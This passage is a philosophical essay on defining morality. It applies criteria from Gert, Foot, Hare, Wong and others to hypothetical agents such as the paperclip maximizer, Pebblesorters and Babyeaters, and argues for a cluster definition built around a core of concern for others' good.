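According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Gert defined morality as the informal public system that all rational people would advocate under specified conditions. A system is *public* if everyone it applies to can know it and can follow it without being irrational, and *informal* if no judge or procedure settles every dispute. Gert thought the goal of morality is to lessen harm. Advocating a code doesn't require following it, so a rational psychopath could recommend a rule against assault while planning to break it.

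One possible condition is that people don't know their own position in society. A Babyeater who didn't know whether it would survive would face about a 99% chance that the adults would eat it, so it would be unlikely to recommend the custom. It might be more willing to recommend the Babyeaters' rules about honor.

It is less clear who counts as a rational person. If paperclip maximizers count, there may be no code that all rational people would advocate, since a maximizer has no reason of its own to want less harm. If they don't, the definition must exclude them for some reason, which may simply be that they don't care about harm.

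Gert's definition is also better suited to identifying the correct morality than to deciding whether a society has one. According to the encyclopedia, it is possible that no society has ever endorsed morality in this sense. A moral realist can still say that actual societies have moralities, all of them defective to some degree. On that view, the Babyeaters' code could be a badly defective morality.

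### The marks applied to seven cases

In the table, the tests are applied to the code each species lives by and to the maximizer's single goal. The psychopath is the pure type philosophers often have in mind, and his entries cover what he cares about, not the rules he can recite. The devoted parent's entries cover only the love for one child. The near-human alien balances honesty and loyalty a little differently from most people.

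| Mark | Paperclip maximizer | Pebble-sorters | Baby-eaters | Super Happy People | Psychopath | Devoted parent | Near-human alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds even if the agent never perceives the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Terminal concern for others' well-being | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Concern about what beings exist | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
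| Impartiality | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Disapproval of those who fail to disapprove | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Universal prescriptions (Hare, 1963) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Defense by appeal to someone's good or harm (Foot) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| All rational people would advocate it (Gert) | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |

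Several entries are debatable. The maximizer gets "partly" for disapproval because its punishments would only be a tactic. The Babyeaters get "yes" for concern because they love their friends and even their children, although duty overrides that love. They are impartial among parents, since no parent may hide a child, but not between parents and children. They presumably want descendants who will keep the custom, though perhaps only for the custom's sake.

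The Super Happy People are horrified that humans tolerate suffering, but they seem more interested in curing humans than in blaming them. All rational people might advocate the goal of ending pain, but not the plan to alter adults who refuse.

Even a pure psychopath may want some things he will never see, such as revenge after his death. Rating his concern as "partly" is generous, and rests on the finding that people with more psychopathic traits give harm less weight rather than ignoring it. In an argument he would count only harm to himself, which in Foot's view puts him outside moral discussion.

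The parent's love is the most mixed case. "Save my child first" isn't universal because it refers to an individual, but most devoted parents would accept the universal principle that parents should save their own children first. They would also disapprove of neglectful parents and of relatives who ignored the neglect. They care what kind of person their child becomes, but this is a narrow interest in what beings exist. All rational people might advocate parental love, but within limits that a devoted parent would sometimes exceed.

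The alien's "yes" for Gert's mark depends on the system being informal. An informal system leaves some disputes unsettled, so it allows slightly different ways of weighing honesty against loyalty.

The Pebblesorters have every mark that concerns only the form of a preference or rule. They care about heaps they will never see, apply one standard to everyone, enforce it on one another and can prescribe it universally. The only marks they lack concern the good of some being, the kinds of beings that exist, or what all rational people would advocate. Anyone who wants to exclude them therefore needs a mark that concerns the content of a preference or rule.

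### The Babyeaters and past human societies

A content mark that excludes the Babyeaters is much harder to find. In the blog post *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, the novelist Peter Watts calls their civilization "undeniably moral". Some readers will think this goes too far, but the marks they might use to exclude the Babyeaters tend to exclude some humans too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the only content all human moralities share is some concern about harm to some people. The Babyeaters have that concern. A stricter test that required a morality to forbid killing innocent children would rule out the Incas, who sacrificed children, and the Romans, who left unwanted newborns outdoors, where many died. Historians don't conclude that these societies had no morality.

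Requiring a morality to protect most of those who live under it would not separate the Babyeaters from every human society, even though no human society could kill as large a share of its children as they do and survive. About nine in ten people in eighteenth-century Jamaica were enslaved, under rules that gave them very little protection. The colonists who enforced those rules also had familiar views about promises, theft and family duty.

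A mark based on function has a similar problem. Luco (2014) defines a moral system as one that enables mutually beneficial cooperation, a definition with the advantage of not mentioning humans. The Babyeaters' code enables adults to cooperate but does nothing for the children they eat, and slavery likewise helped masters cooperate at the expense of slaves. Both pass if a code only has to benefit some of those under it, and both fail if it has to benefit everyone. The encyclopedia entry adds that a code might fail to perform its function and still be a morality, just as a failing heart is still a heart.

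The most promising criterion is that a code counts as a morality if its worst rules would disappear once its followers had their facts right. People who sacrificed children to please the gods were wrong about the gods, and might have stopped if they had known better. The Babyeaters don't seem to be making a factual mistake. This probably separates the Babyeaters from many past societies, but not all, since Roman crowds knew what happened to gladiators. Under this criterion, whether a society has a morality today would also depend on an unknown future.

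It seems better to accept that the Babyeaters have a morality and that part of it is monstrous. This concedes very little, because a group can have a morality without being good. Someone who still won't call the Babyeaters' values a morality should be prepared to say the same about the values of some human societies.

### What an adequate category must do

These cases suggest six demands on any category meant to cover agents that share only some human values:

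- **It must sort the clear cases.** The near-human alien should qualify as having at least some morality, and the paperclip maximizer should not.
- **It must resist relabeling.** A new description of a goal should not change the result.
- **It must not favor humans by definition.** One check is to let aliens use the same marks on us. A Babyeater who applied Foot's mark would conclude that humans have a morality.
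- **It must keep agency apart from patiency.** All the marks in the table concern what an agent values, so failing them can't show that others may hurt it.
- **It must handle borderline cases**, such as the parent's love, without an arbitrary jump.
- **It must help people decide how to act** toward the agents it covers.

The psychologist Audun Dahl has partly overlapping criteria for how researchers should define morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wants a definition to be easy to apply but reasonably close to ordinary use, to pick out common psychological characteristics, to distinguish moral attitudes from other attitudes about what people should do, and not to depend on the researcher's own moral views. Dahl sees no need for a single correct definition, as long as researchers are clear about which one they use. That is sensible for research, but a crew that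 meets aliens also has to decide what to do about them.

The demand to resist relabeling is in tension with the demand to avoid favoring humans. Defining the category by the content of an agent's values excludes the Pebblesorters, but a Pebblesorter could complain that a mark based on well-being is as parochial as one based on heaps. A partial answer is that any being that others can harm has a stake in whether its neighbors care about harm, including Pebblesorters if they can suffer, while only Pebblesorters have a stake in the size of heaps. This gives a Pebblesorter no reason to care about anyone else's well-being, but it does show that the mark isn't just a human taste.

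### A cluster definition

Since no single mark works, perhaps a large enough set of them does. Many ordinary concepts seem to have this structure. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but both are birds. Wong's *Morality, Definition of* discusses the possibility that the concept of morality is built around typical examples in this way, which would help explain why its definitions vary. Lukes's *Moral* suggests that identifying moral phenomena requires at least some concepts from a list that includes obligation, virtue, justice, blame and purity.

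Lukes's list is a reasonable guide to human societies but may be too broad for aliens. Pebblesorters presumably have obligations to scatter incorrect heaps, and blame those who don't. Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, gives an even broader description, which includes what people consider "proper or improper". That would cover how Pebblesorters see a heap of 91 pebbles, which they consider highly improper.

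The marks in the table give a more demanding cluster. If "yes" counts as 1 and "partly" as ½, the scores out of 8 are:

- near-human alien: 8
- Super Happy People: 7
- Babyeaters: 6½
- devoted parent: 6
- Pebblesorters: 4
- paperclip maximizer: 3½
- psychopath: 1

A cutoff of 5 appears to work well. It excludes the Pebblesorters and the maximizer and admits everyone else except the psychopath.

But this success depends on which marks are on the list. Wong treats prescriptivity and universalizability as separate formal features of morality, and adds that moral judgments override other considerations, don't depend on authority and concern objective facts. Including all of these would bring the list to 12 marks. The Pebblesorters have all the additions. Their judgments don't depend on authority, for example, because no leader can make 91 prime. Their score would rise to 8 out of 12, and the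 maximizer's to 7½. A cutoff of 5 out of 8 equals 7½ out of 12, so both would now qualify, although neither has changed. The same problem arose with the being that had 19 of 20 moral components.

The cluster needs a core to prevent this. If a code must give some weight to the good of others for its own sake, and also have enough of the other marks, then the Pebblesorters' code doesn't qualify, however many formal marks it has. The other marks are still useful because they distinguish a morality from simple affection, such as a dog's love for one person, which has the core but not much else.

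This core may seem to exclude too much of human morality. Sinnott-Armstrong points out that many people morally condemn acts they don't think hurt anyone, such as burning a flag. According to the encyclopedia, someone's upbringing could plausibly even lead him to believe that it is morally wrong for grown men to wear shorts. Giner-Sorolla, Myers and Rottman (2023) likewise warn in *Reply to Dahl (2023)* that moral content is varied and that premature definitions should not constrain it.

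The best response is to apply the core to a whole code rather than to each rule. A society that forbids shorts also forbids assault, so its code qualifies and the rule about shorts can belong to it. But if a tribe of Pebblesorters cared even slightly about their friends, their rule about heaps could then count as part of a morality too. Making the core require more than slight concern would avoid this, but there is no obvious way to say how much more.

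The cluster definition meets most of the six demands if it has a core. It sorts the clear cases, and relabeling doesn't affect it as long as the core concerns an agent's reasons. It mentions no species. It can treat the parent's love as a borderline case and explain why, since impartiality is the main thing the love lacks. It separates agency from patiency only if people remember that it classifies codes, so the psychopath's score of 1 doesn't measure how much a broken leg hurts him.

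The total score is least helpful in deciding how to act. The Babyeaters score slightly higher than the devoted parent, but that doesn't mean they would take better care of children. The individual scores are more informative. A being that cares about others may change its behavior when it learns that it is hurting them. One that accepts universal rules may respond when somebody shows that it is breaking its own rules. A community that punishes those who tolerate cheating may be able to enforce a treaty.

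People may therefore need different definitions for different purposes. *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, an essay on LessWrong, compares moral words to "sound" in the puzzle about whether a tree that falls unheard makes a sound. The answer depends on what someone means by "sound", and more than one meaning can be useful. A crew that wants a trading partner might care mostly about the formal marks, which the Pebblesorters have. If the crew needed someone to look after an injured passenger, they would have to ask whether the Pebblesorters cared about anything besides heaps.
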